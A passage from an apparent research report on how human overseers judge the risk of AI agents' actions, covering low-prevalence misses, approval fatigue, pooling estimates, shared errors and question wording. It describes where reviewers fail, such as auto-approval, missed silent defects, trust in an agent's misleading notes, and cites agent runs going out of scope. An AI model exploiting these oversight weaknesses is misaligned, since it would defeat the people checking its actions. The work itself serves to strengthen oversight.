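In state 1 the annotators agree about the risk, but B is not applying the threshold. Engineers can correct her label without asking her. State 2 is so close to the threshold that small differences decide the label. In state 3, C has noticed something the others missed, counts something different as danger, or has made a slip. Engineers cannot tell which from her estimate alone. If they ask her again a week later, she probably won't repeat a slip, but a different definition of danger will produce a high estimate again.

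Overseers can agree on a label even when the outcome is uncertain. If a state has a 50% chance of danger, three competent overseers should all label it dangerous at a threshold of α = 10%.

### Missing what is rare

Annotators in studies usually see plenty of failures, but an overseer of a good system may see very few. People who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised the share missed from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe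 trials* (2026) adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

The main cause is a stricter cut-off for how much evidence people need before they report a target, rather than poorer eyesight. For an overseer, some of this change would be correct. Suppose a warning sign is five times as common in dangerous states as in safe ones. A state with the sign has a 36% chance of being dangerous if 10% of all states are dangerous, but only a 4.8% chance if 1% are. She should therefore take the same sign less seriously in a safer system, but her cut-off for the chance of danger should stay at α.

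Feedback can improve calibration, but in several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the rise in misses for rare targets was larger with feedback or appeared only with it, probably because feedback taught people how rare the targets were. Without feedback, people sometimes instead widen a category as its members become rarer. An overseer who never learns the outcomes might therefore start calling mild states dangerous as an agent improves.

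Time on watch also matters. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on this to experiments published in 1948, in which people detected fewer brief signals the longer they watched. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a fall of 15% in 30 minutes on a monotonous task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of this decline, too, comes from a stricter cut-off for reporting a signal. If so, asking a tired overseer for probabilities instead of labels would help, unless she has stopped paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude from an experiment with 60 people that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets.

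In most of these tasks, a target is either on the screen or not. Overseers reading a transcript usually have more time but no single object to look for, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them.

### Fatigue in reviewing agents

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, and some people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity as both naming such approval fatigue as a core weakness. Watching an agent closely does not guarantee careful review, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers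 who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely.

Even fresh reviewers miss a great deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions would have broken the user's instructions, often because of something the agent had done several steps before. One agent, told to send an auditor summary totals only, had copied raw invoice rows into the file it now wanted to send. Each participant saw one of four displays:

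| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

If a denial counts as a "dangerous" label, sensitivity (d′) rises from 1.26 with the first display to 1.77 with the last, so people were not just denying more requests. Most of the gain came from extra information, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The study is unusually relevant because participants judged the consequence of an action before it happened, though they looked only one step ahead. Half the actions were unsafe, so the study did not test how well people recognize danger when it is rare.

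The median decision with the last display took 33 seconds. At that pace, one person would need 45 hours to review the 4,897 actions that each penetration tester labelled.

A clearer display can also increase confidence without increasing accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of a web-browsing agent's work with 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Those who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that 36 people checking a coding agent's work readily noticed failures that set off a visible alarm, but often missed silent defects while feeling confident.

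Sending a tired reviewer more cases could make a system less safe, but the evidence is a simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything and 42% when she saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. These figures follow from the assumed curve, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. The three reviewers whose disagreement Turan reports (kappa 0.52) were also simulated, by a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict character.

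*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting each reviewer's load and planting failures to measure how many the reviewer catches. For an overseer, the planted cases should be states that engineers have already rerun, so that the correct label is known. There is better evidence that planted cases measure misses than that they reduce them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases raised detection no more than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven ways to reduce misses, including having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

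### Averaging estimates

When overseers give probabilities, the simplest way to pool them is to take the average. If n people give probabilities pᵢ with average p̄, and the outcome y is 1 for danger and 0 for none, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average estimate equals the mean of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the estimates. If three overseers say 4%, 6% and 32%, the average is 14%, and its squared error is 0.016 lower than the mean of theirs, whether or not danger follows. This gain is guaranteed only relative to that mean, so the best overseer may still do better than the average estimate.

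The label can depend on the pooling method, so an organisation should choose its method before it sees the estimates. With α = 10%, a majority vote on those three estimates gives "safe", while their average of 14% gives "dangerous". Averaging the log-odds instead gives 9.7%, which is "safe".

How much pooling helps depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If each person's log-odds error has variance σ², and a share ρ of that variance is common to everyone, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

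σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as more people join, but the first does not. For a state with a 5% chance of danger, α = 10% and σ = 1, the pooled label is wrong this often:

| Overseers | No shared error | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 15.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 14.5% |

Three overseers with separate errors are wrong 13.1% of the time when they vote on labels, compared with 9.8% when they average their log-odds. Voting loses some of the benefit of pooling because it counts an estimate of 9% the same as one of 0.1%.

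### Pushing the average outward

Averaging overseers' estimates can understate the risk. Suppose that 2% of states are dangerous and three overseers each raise their estimate to 8% after noticing a warning sign. The average of 8% is right if they all noticed the same sign. But if they noticed three different, independent signs, the combined evidence implies a 61% chance that the state is dangerous.

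Statisticians therefore sometimes push the average away from a starting point, as those on the Good Judgment Project did with their volunteers' forecasts. In log-odds, with L̄ as the average estimate and L₀ as the starting point, the adjusted value is

L₀ + a × (L̄ − L₀)

where a is 1 for people with identical evidence and n for n people with entirely separate evidence. The starting point matters a great deal when danger is rare. Pushing 8% away from 50% with a = 2 gives 0.75%, which is "safe" at α = 10%. Pushing it away from the base rate of 2% gives 27%, which is "dangerous". Only the second is justified here, since the overseers' evidence had raised their estimates. Overseers who read the same transcript share most of their evidence, so a should usually be close to 1. Engineers can estimate it from past states with known outcomes.

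### Weighting people by accuracy

If some overseers are much more accurate than others, weighting them equally can make the pooled estimate less accurate. Khaw and colleagues' most and least consistent participants had random errors with standard deviations of 0.44 and 1.21 in log-odds. A plain average of two such people's estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.64, worse than the better person's alone. The best weights are inversely proportional to each person's error variance. Here they are 88% and 12%, and they give a standard deviation of 0.41, only slightly below the better person's 0.44.

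When people give yes-or-no labels and their errors are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability c is ln(c/(1 − c)). Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and outvotes three people who are right 70% of the time, who get 0.85 each. But the weights have to be estimated from each person's track record, and when failures are rare, a short record is not enough to tell a careful overseer from one who always says "safe".

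In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It estimates a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each person. The method first provisionally treats the majority label for each state as correct and calculates each person's error rates against those labels. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each state is dangerous, recalculates the error rates from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. With yes-or-no labels, the method needs at least three people, because when only two people label the states and they disagree, their labels don't show who is wrong.

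The results can overrule a majority. Take three overseers who each recognise 90% of dangerous states and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, when 2% of states are dangerous. If two of the three flag a state, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)/(0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 15.5%

If all three overseers flag it, the chance is 93.7%. Both results assume that the overseers' errors are independent given the true label. If they always make the same errors, three flags give no more information than one, and the chance when all three flag it is 15.5%.

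### Learning from imperfect labels

A program that learns a safety rule from overseers' labels can allow for mistakes in them, whereas Learn-pCTL discards every rule that contradicts a label. If overseers are right 95% of the time, each label that contradicts a rule makes that rule 19 times less likely (0.95/0.05) relative to a rule that matches the label, but does not exclude it. The program can then select a simple rule with one contradiction over a complicated rule with none. If overseers miss unsafe cases and raise false alarms at different rates, the two kinds of contradiction reduce a rule's likelihood by different factors.

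Known error rates can also correct a count of dangerous states. If people or programs flag a share q of states, with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the true share is

(q − F)/(H − F)

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and colleagues used this to correct an LLM judge that read runs in which a simpler test had found no violation. An expert's check of 100 verdicts showed that the judge had missed no violations but had wrongly flagged an estimated 9.5% of clean runs. The judge had flagged 22.7% of the Claude Opus 4.8 runs that passed the simpler test, and the correction lowers this to 14.6%. The share of all the model's runs that stayed in scope then rises from 70.0% to 77.4%. The correction improves the overall estimate but doesn't identify which flagged runs were clean.

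### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. Its notes describe the folder as a duplicate, but there is a 30% chance that it holds the only copy of some customer records. Three overseers read the notes and believe them, which lowers each estimate by 2 in log-odds. Their individual errors are +0.5, 0 and −0.5:

| | Shared error | Own error | Estimate | Label at α = 10% |
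|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | −2 | +0.5 | 8.7% | safe |
| Overseer B | −2 | 0 | 5.5% | safe |
| Overseer C | −2 | −0.5 | 3.4% | safe |
| Average of log-odds | −2 | 0 | 5.5% | safe |
| Correct answer | | | 30.0% | dangerous |

Averaging completely removes the individual errors but not the shared one. The public's average estimate of deaths from heart disease was far too low for the same reason. Weighting the estimates would not correct it, because any weighted average lies between 3.4% and 8.7%. Under Dawid and Skene's method, the unanimous label would count as strong evidence of safety. If a fourth overseer opened the folder and said "dangerous", her disagreement would lower her estimated accuracy, and after several such cases it would be the lowest of the four. A program that tolerates wrong labels would not help either. If overseers regularly believe such notes, their mistakes follow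 a pattern, which the program would learn as part of the rule.

Some annotation projects check labels that all annotators agree on. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labelled how a safety system should respond to requests involving images, and gave the same answer in 23,787 cases. The project sent 932 of these for a further decision because a model had judged them differently. For overseers' judgments, rerunning the agent is a better check than asking a model, because a model that reads the same notes as the overseers may also be misled by them. Engineers could rerun the agent from a random sample of the states that everyone called safe. They could also give one overseer different evidence from the rest, such as the contents of the folder without the agent's description of it.

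## Ways of asking about the time horizon

Pooling cannot correct a mistake that every overseer makes, and misjudging how risk builds up over many steps is a common one. A better question might prevent it. With a horizon of 20 steps and a threshold of 10%, the overseer's question is:

> Starting from this state, is the chance that the agent reaches danger within 20 steps at least 10%?

Engineers can word the question of how likely an AI system is to fail within a set number of steps in several ways without changing the correct answer. In some studies of these wordings, people had to work out or estimate the risk over a period themselves, and in others they only read a figure that someone else had calculated. An overseer usually has to estimate the risk, so the second group of studies is useful to her only if engineers can supply the figure.

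### Counting the runs that are still safe

McCloy and colleagues tested a wording that leads people through the calculation one period at a time. In one problem, everyone in a village has a 30% chance of catching an eye infection each year, and people were asked how many of 1,000 villagers would avoid infection in the first year, over two years and over three years. In the standard version, each question was about all 1,000 villagers. In the "subset" version, the second question was only about those who had avoided infection in the first year, and the third only about those who had also avoided it in the second. The correct answers to the subset version are 700 out of 1,000, 490 out of 700 and 343 out of 490, so 657 villagers catch the infection at least once.

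This wording might help because people often lose track of who is still healthy. The correct method is to multiply the number of healthy people by the risk, subtract the result, and repeat both steps with the new number. Someone who repeats only the subtraction gets 700, 400 and 100, while someone who subtracts 300 from the original 1,000 each time gets 700 every year. McCloy and colleagues found both mistakes in participants' rough work.

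The first experiment had 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, who used pencil and paper but no calculators. Each solved the infection problem, one about a contraceptive with a 10% yearly risk of pregnancy, and one about a fruit with a 20% risk of illness per portion. Half of them read the risks as percentages and the other half as frequencies, such as "30 out of every 100 people". The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 24:

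| Wording | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Standard | 16.7 | 14.2 |

The subset wording raised the average from 15.4 to 22.0, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It also doubled the average number of correct answers about the probability of at least one harmful event, from 1.06 to 2.12 out of three. Of the 19 people who saw this wording, 17 used the correct method on at least two problems, compared with 7 of the other 18.

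Accuracy did not reliably differ between risks stated as frequencies (average 18.3) and risks stated as percentages (average 19.3). Some psychologists, including Gigerenzer, have argued that frequencies make probability problems easier, and with nine or ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Everyone gave their answers as numbers of people, so the experiment varied only how the risk was stated.

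In the second experiment, 58 students solved the fruit problem, with the risk stated as a percentage, and said how many people would fall ill for the first time after each portion. The correct answers are 200, 160 and 128, or 488 in total. Students who saw the subset wording gave an average of 6.08 correct answers out of eight, and the others gave 4.32. In the subset group, 18 of the 31 students got the total right, compared with 7 of the 27 others.

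Counting new victims seems to be harder than counting the people who are still well. On the same fruit problem in the first experiment, the averages had been 7.80 with the subset wording and 4.78 without it. The two experiments had different participants, so this comparison is less certain than the others, but it suggests asking an overseer about safe runs:

> Imagine 1,000 runs of the agent from this state. How many are still out of danger after 5 steps? Of those, how many are still out of danger after 10 steps? Of those, how many after 15? Of those, how many after 20?

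A computer can subtract the last answer from 1,000 and label the state dangerous if the result is 100 or more. Here are the correct answers for two agents from earlier examples, one with a constant per-step risk of 1% and one that misreads its instructions in one run out of ten:

| Runs still out of danger | Constant risk | Occasional misreading |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | 951 | 959 |
| After 10 steps | 904 | 935 |
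| After 15 steps | 860 | 921 |
| After 20 steps | 818 | 912 |
| Runs that reached danger | 182 | 88 |
| Label at α = 10% | dangerous | safe |

Both agents have a 1% risk at the first step, but the question leads to the correct label for each. The question works even when steps depend on each other, because it is always about the runs that are still safe.

McCloy and colleagues told participants the risk for each period, which never changed, and asked them to estimate the total risk. An overseer would be given no figures and would have to judge how many of the 1,000 runs survive the first five steps. The experiments therefore show that the wording helps people combine risks, but not that it helps them judge each one.

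### Asking about a single step

Engineers can avoid the problem of combining risks by asking about one step and leaving the rest to a computer:

> If the agent has not reached danger yet, what is the chance that it will do so at its next step?

The computer then works out 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ from her answer, p. This prevents her from averaging or adding the risks, although small errors in p can still change the label.

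The method fails if the next step is not typical of the later ones. Suppose an agent will spend 15 steps reading files, with a 0.1% risk at each, and then 5 steps changing a live database, with a 3% risk at each. An overseer who correctly answers "0.1%" about the next step leads the computer to a total of 2.0%, and the label is "safe". The correct total is

1 − 0.999¹⁵ × 0.97⁵ = 15.4%

so the state is dangerous at a threshold of 10%. A better question asks about each stage separately:

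> What will the agent do in its next 20 steps? How many steps will each stage take, and what is the risk at each step if nothing has gone wrong before it?

Dependent steps cause a different error. Suppose the overseer is 95% sure that the agent has understood its task, in which case the risk is 0.1% at every step. If it has misunderstood, the risk is 10% at every step. Her correct answer about the next step is the average, 0.595%, which the computer turns into 11.3% over 20 steps. But the total should be calculated separately for each possibility and then averaged:

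0.95 × (1 − 0.999²⁰) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 6.3%

The state is safe at a threshold of 10%, but the computer labels it dangerous. An agent that has been safe for ten steps has probably understood the task, so asking about stages would solve this problem only if the overseer lowered her estimates for the later stages. It is simpler to ask her how likely the agent is to misunderstand the task, and what the risk would be if it did and if it didn't.

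### Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities

Sometimes an overseer has to combine risks without a computer's help, for example while watching an agent live. Logarithms could make this easier by replacing multiplication with addition. *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea in three experiments.

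The third experiment is the closest to combining probabilities across steps. Thirty students read the chances that a patient had each of two unrelated viruses and estimated the chance that the patient had both. The chance that an agent stays safe at both of two independent steps is calculated the same way. Half of the students worked with ordinary probabilities and half with their base-10 logarithms, where 10% is −1 and 1% is −2. If the logarithms for the two viruses are −0.07 and −0.50, they add up to −0.57, which is a 27% chance of having both.

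When the students knew only what the scale meant, the median error was 3.5 percentage points with probabilities and 1.8 with logarithms, a difference that could be due to chance. After an explanation of the rule for combining the numbers, the errors fell to 1.4 points with probabilities and 0.3 with logarithms, a statistically significant difference.

The other two experiments used medical diagnosis problems. Students combined the base rate of a disease with the strength of a positive test result, using percentages, odds (such as 1 to 100) or the logarithms of odds. In the first experiment, one group learned only how to read each scale, while another also learned the rule. In the second, students did not learn the rule but solved 180 practice problems and saw the correct answer after each. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right:

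| Format | Scale explained | Rule also explained | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Odds | 20% | 53% | 35% |
| Logarithms of odds | 21% | 85% | 73% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because students combined only two numbers when using odds or logarithms but three when using percentages. They had to multiply the odds and add the logarithms. With percentages, practice made students' errors smaller, but they never did better than the best possible weighted sum.

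Juslin and colleagues call the improvements "nominal", because a student can add the numbers correctly without understanding what they mean. All the students also received the numbers they had to combine. For an overseer, the risk scores from the whisky production-line experiment are more convenient than logarithms of probabilities, because small risks don't turn into tiny decimals. She could use a printed card that converts risks to scores:

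> For each stage of the next 20 steps, find the risk per step on the card and multiply its score by the number of steps in that stage. Do the results add up to at least 15.2?

For the agent that reads files and then changes a database, each reading step scores 0.144 and each database step scores 4.39. The total is 24.1, above the 15.2 that corresponds to a 10% threshold. Like the computer's calculation, the sum is correct only if each score reflects the risk at that step given that nothing has gone wrong earlier.

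The logarithms of odds in the diagnosis problems serve a different purpose, updating an estimate after a warning sign. A 1% chance of danger is about −2 on this scale, and a sign that is three times as common in dangerous states as in safe ones adds 0.48. The result is −1.52, or a 2.9% chance.

### Stating the risk over a longer period

Small risks can be hard to take seriously, so risk communicators sometimes state them over a longer period. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (Parmar and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of driving, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury on each trip and a 1 in 3 chance over a lifetime. These figures are inconsistent, because at 1 in 10,000 per trip, someone who makes two trips a day would reach a 1 in 3 chance in about five and a half years. The lifetime figure would fit a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per trip. Even specialists can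 miss a tenfold error when converting a risk from one period to another.

Stating a risk over a longer period can make people more concerned about it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that people favoured seat belts more after reading the risk of a lifetime of driving than after reading the risk of one trip. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found that people saw more danger in floods when they read the 30-year risk than when they read the one-year risk. In both studies, the researchers gave people the risk. Greater concern does not show that people understood the risk more accurately. In an overseer, it might only lower the cut-off at which she says "dangerous".

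The flood study by De La Maza and colleagues found more accurate judgements too, but again people received the figure for the whole period. Asking an overseer to estimate the risk over a longer period is a different matter. With a threshold of 0.1%, the question might be:

> Suppose the agent started from this state 100 separate times and took 20 steps each time. Is there at least a 9.5% chance that one or more of these runs would reach danger?

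The new threshold is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The question has the same correct answer as the original because the 100 runs are independent and start from the same state. Asking about a single run of 2,000 steps would not be equivalent, because the agent would soon reach other states with different risks.

This wording replaces a tiny threshold with a familiar one, but the overseer must combine more risks. If the chance of danger in one run is 0.2%, the chance across 100 runs is 18.1%, and the correct label is "dangerous". An overseer who ignores the number of runs will answer "0.2%" and label the state safe. With the original threshold, the same estimate would have given her the correct label. Longer periods are therefore better for reporting a risk calculated by a computer than for asking a person to estimate one.

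### Showing the overseer a calculated risk

If engineers have enough recorded runs to calculate the risk over the whole horizon, they can show it to the overseer directly. Parmar and Thomas tested such a display, meant for pilots avoiding storms, on 324 university students. The students saw a flight path on weather radar images and decided whether it was safe. A path was unsafe if it would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather during the next 45 minutes. Three of the four groups also saw the percentage probability that this would happen at least once. Parmar and Thomas used percentages because earlier research on wind forecasts had found that people made more errors with frequencies.

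The displayed probabilities were more accurate for some groups than for others. After each decision, the students rated their confidence, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate Brier scores, on which lower is better and always answering "50%" earns 0.25:

| Accuracy of the display | Display's Brier score | Students' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No display | | 0.24 |
| About that of current forecasts | 0.18 | 0.22 |
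| Possible with some technical progress | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Probably out of reach for weather forecasts | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Without the display, the students did hardly better than guessing. The display helped, and more accurate displays helped more, but every group still scored worse than the display alone, so the students would have done better to copy its probabilities than to combine them with their own reading of the radar images.

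Practice with feedback narrowed the gap. In the group with the most accurate display, the students' score improved from 0.18 in the training phase to 0.12 in the test phase. But within each test storm, the students' decisions got worse from the first to the fourth, perhaps because they did not see new radar loops or feedback until the end. An overseer may likewise need the display updated during a long run.

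These students read a risk and decided how far to trust it, without having to calculate it. An overseer could do the same with a figure from recorded runs:

> In past runs, the agent reached danger within 20 steps from 12% of states like this one. Now that you have looked at this state, what chance would you give?

Engineers could compare the Brier scores of her answers with those of the original figures. If her answers scored worse, as the students' did, the engineers should use the original figures. She may do better than the students, because she can notice details that the recorded runs do not capture. The experiment also does not show how people use such a display when danger is rare, because half of its flight paths were unsafe.

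A display can show both the total risk and how it builds up. Fansher and colleagues compared ways of presenting the risk of meeting an infected person at a Thanksgiving dinner for ten. In November 2020, they showed people a bar chart of the total risk, the chart with a personal story about COVID-19, the story alone, or a series of pictures that explained the total step by step. They analysed the answers of 532 people who planned to eat with others outside their household.

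All four groups had just been told the risk, so they gave similar figures for it after the presentation, but their concern changed in different ways. People who saw only the bar chart became about 5 points less worried on a 100-point scale. People who read only the story became about 4 points more worried, though this change did not meet the researchers' strict standard for significance. People can therefore read the same probability correctly and still differ in how much it worries them.

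A second study, in early 2022, used an imaginary disease. This time, concern did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the step-by-step pictures rated their understanding 12 points higher and their trust in the data 9 points higher than people who saw a single picture of the total. The researchers did not test whether participants could work out such a risk themselves. The 40% total was too high because it came from adding the guests' risks, so a clear explanation can make people more confident in a wrong figure.

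A similar display could show an overseer 100 runs and mark those that have reached danger. With a constant risk of 1% per step, about 5 runs would be marked after 5 steps and about 18 after 20. Engineers should test whether the display improves her labels, since she could feel that she understands it without labeling any better.

### Fixing the time or fixing the probability

The original question fixes the number of steps and asks about the probability. Engineers could instead fix the probability and ask about the number of steps:

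> After how many steps does the chance that the agent has reached danger first rise to 10%? Answer "never" if it does not.

Researchers can ask overseers how many steps it will take for the probability of failure to reach a set threshold. A state is dangerous at a horizon of 20 steps if the answer is 20 or less, and the same answer can be used to label the state at any other horizon for that threshold. An estimate of the probability of failure within 20 steps can instead be compared with any threshold, but only at that horizon. Overseers may also find steps easier to imagine than percentages.

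Surveys of AI researchers suggest that the two forms can produce very different answers. In Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers answered questions about future milestones. One milestone was the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey randomly assigned people to one of two forms:

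| Form | What people were asked for | Time until an even chance of this milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | The probability within 10, 20 and 40 years | 34 years |
| Fixed probabilities | The number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 17 years |

The predicted wait was twice as long when the question fixed the years and asked for probabilities as when it fixed the probabilities and asked for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reporting a 2019 survey, found a similar effect, with timelines 57% shorter when the probabilities were fixed. In both surveys, people made their own estimates and were not given a risk to read. The list of periods may have influenced them, since a question about 40 years could suggest that such a long wait is plausible.

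Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. They combined the two with equal weight to produce their overall forecasts.

The description of the event mattered even more than the form of the question. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give an even chance that they could do every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. An overseer's labels might therefore depend more on how engineers describe danger than on how they ask about the horizon.

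If overseers' answers depended on the form of the question as much as the researchers' did, many labels would too. An overseer asked how many steps it would take for the chance of danger to reach 10% might say 14, while her estimates of the probability at different horizons might not reach 10% until step 28. With a 20-step horizon and a 10% threshold, the state would be labeled dangerous based on the first answer and safe based on the second.

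The two forms can also check each other. Her estimate for 20 steps should be at least 10% exactly when she expects the chance to reach 10% by step 20. Here are four possible pairs of answers:

| Chance of danger within 20 steps | Step at which the chance reaches 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 11 | Both say "dangerous" |
| 4% | 60 | Both say "safe" |
| 6% | 15 | Contradiction |
| 25% | Never | Contradiction |

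This check makes no assumption about how the risk changes from step to step. It would detect only contradictions, so an overseer who makes the same mistake in both forms would pass. It works better if engineers ask the two questions at different times, mixed in with questions about other states. Otherwise the overseer may calculate the second answer from the first. Each person in the surveys answered only one form, so the surveys do not show how often one person's answers would conflict.

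People can contradict themselves even when every question takes the same form. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 196 respondents said at least once that a milestone was less likely to have been reached by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The researchers removed these sets of answers. In a labelling task, engineers could instead return such answers to the overseer to revise.

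The question that fixes the probability and asks for a step must allow the answer "never", because some risks level off. For the agent that misreads its instructions in one run out of ten, the chance of danger approaches 10% but never reaches it, so an overseer who had to name the step where it reaches 10% would have to give a wrong answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey that asked AI experts only for dates and included "never" as an option.

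Pairs of answers that agree can still be informative. Suppose an overseer gives an 18% chance of failure within 20 steps and says the chance reaches 10% at step 19. The state counts as dangerous under both answers, but together they imply that a large part of the risk comes at step 20. If the risk were constant, the chance would reach 10% at about step 11. Engineers should ask her what she expects the agent to do at step 20. She may have noticed a risky command in its plan, or she may have guessed the number of steps.

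## Ways of asking about the probability

However engineers describe the number of steps, the overseer still has to compare the chance of failure with 10%. Instead of a yes or no, engineers can ask her for a number, a word, a range or a comparison, and they can help her before she answers. Psychologists have tried most of these methods on students and volunteers, who judged things like temperatures, football scores and the risk of disease. Some of the results have not held up well, and others seem to contradict each other.

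### A number instead of a yes or no

The simplest change is to leave the threshold out of the question:

> What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the agent reaches danger within 20 steps?

A computer then compares the answer with α, which stops the overseer from applying her own threshold. People's thresholds vary widely. In interviews for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public gave figures from 0.5% to 60% for what they would consider a high risk. The most common answer was 10%, given by seven people, and more than half were unclear about why they had picked their number. In the focus groups for *How Uncertainty Influences Lay People's Attitudes and Risk Perceptions*, many people preferred a "50% rule", under which only figures above 50% were high. An overseer who used this rule would call a state safe even if it had a 40% chance of danger.

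These people were talking about their own health, and nobody had given them a threshold. Overseers told to use a 10% threshold should differ less.

A number is only as good as the estimate behind it, and the wording of the question can affect that too. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes experiments by Williams and Mandel, who found that people judged more accurately when the question named both possible outcomes. For an overseer, that would be:

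> How likely is the agent to reach danger within 20 steps, rather than stay out of danger for all 20?

### When 50% means "no idea"

Surveys that let people write down any number tend to get too many answers of 50%, even about unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) concluded that some people write 50 in the sense of "fifty-fifty", to say that they have no idea. The extra 50s disappeared when people answered on a scale that showed the possible answers.

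An overseer who writes 50% because she has no idea labels the state dangerous if α = 10% and safe if α = 60%. Her answer also distorts averages. If two other overseers say 3% and 4%, the average of all three is 19%.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, worked on redistributing the surplus answers over the rest of the scale. This could repair the overall pattern of a group's answers, but a label depends on one overseer's answer about one state. A follow-up question is more useful here. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. Engineers could do the same:

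> Mark the chance of danger within 20 steps on this scale from 0% to 100%. Is your answer an estimate, or do you not know?

The agent could then be rerun from the states the overseer marks "don't know". Using a drawn scale probably matters less. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared drawn scales with a blank for a number. Where the two differed at all, the drawn scales seemed slightly more valid.

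### Scales for small probabilities

A scale of whole percentages is too coarse for a threshold of 0.1%. An overseer who correctly puts a state's chance of danger at 0.4% has to round it to 0%, and the computer will classify the state as safe. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) point out that an answer of 0% can mean that a person feels invulnerable or is rounding. They therefore allowed more precise answers between 0% and 1% when asking people about their risk from swine flu.

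A magnifier scale enlarges the bottom of an ordinary probability scale. The median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary scale and 1 in 100,000 on a magnifier scale. The first estimate is absurdly high, so the magnifier helped. It made no difference to estimates of likely events, such as catching a cold.

However, IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale* warns that these scales are easy to misread because the main part is linear and the enlarged part is logarithmic. A fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 may look the same as a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. People who use the magnifier also tend to judge small risks as less likely. This improves their estimates for an event as rare as the birth of sextuplets, but it could make an overseer miss a real danger.

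Engineers could avoid the mixture of two scales by offering a short list of answers, with a boundary at the threshold:

> Is the chance of danger within 20 steps below 0.01%, from 0.01% up to 0.1%, from 0.1% up to 1%, from 1% up to 10%, or 10% or more?

A list of answers that includes several tiny probabilities lets the overseer express a small probability, but it doesn't help her judge which answer is right. It might also lead her to think that a tiny number is expected.

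### Words

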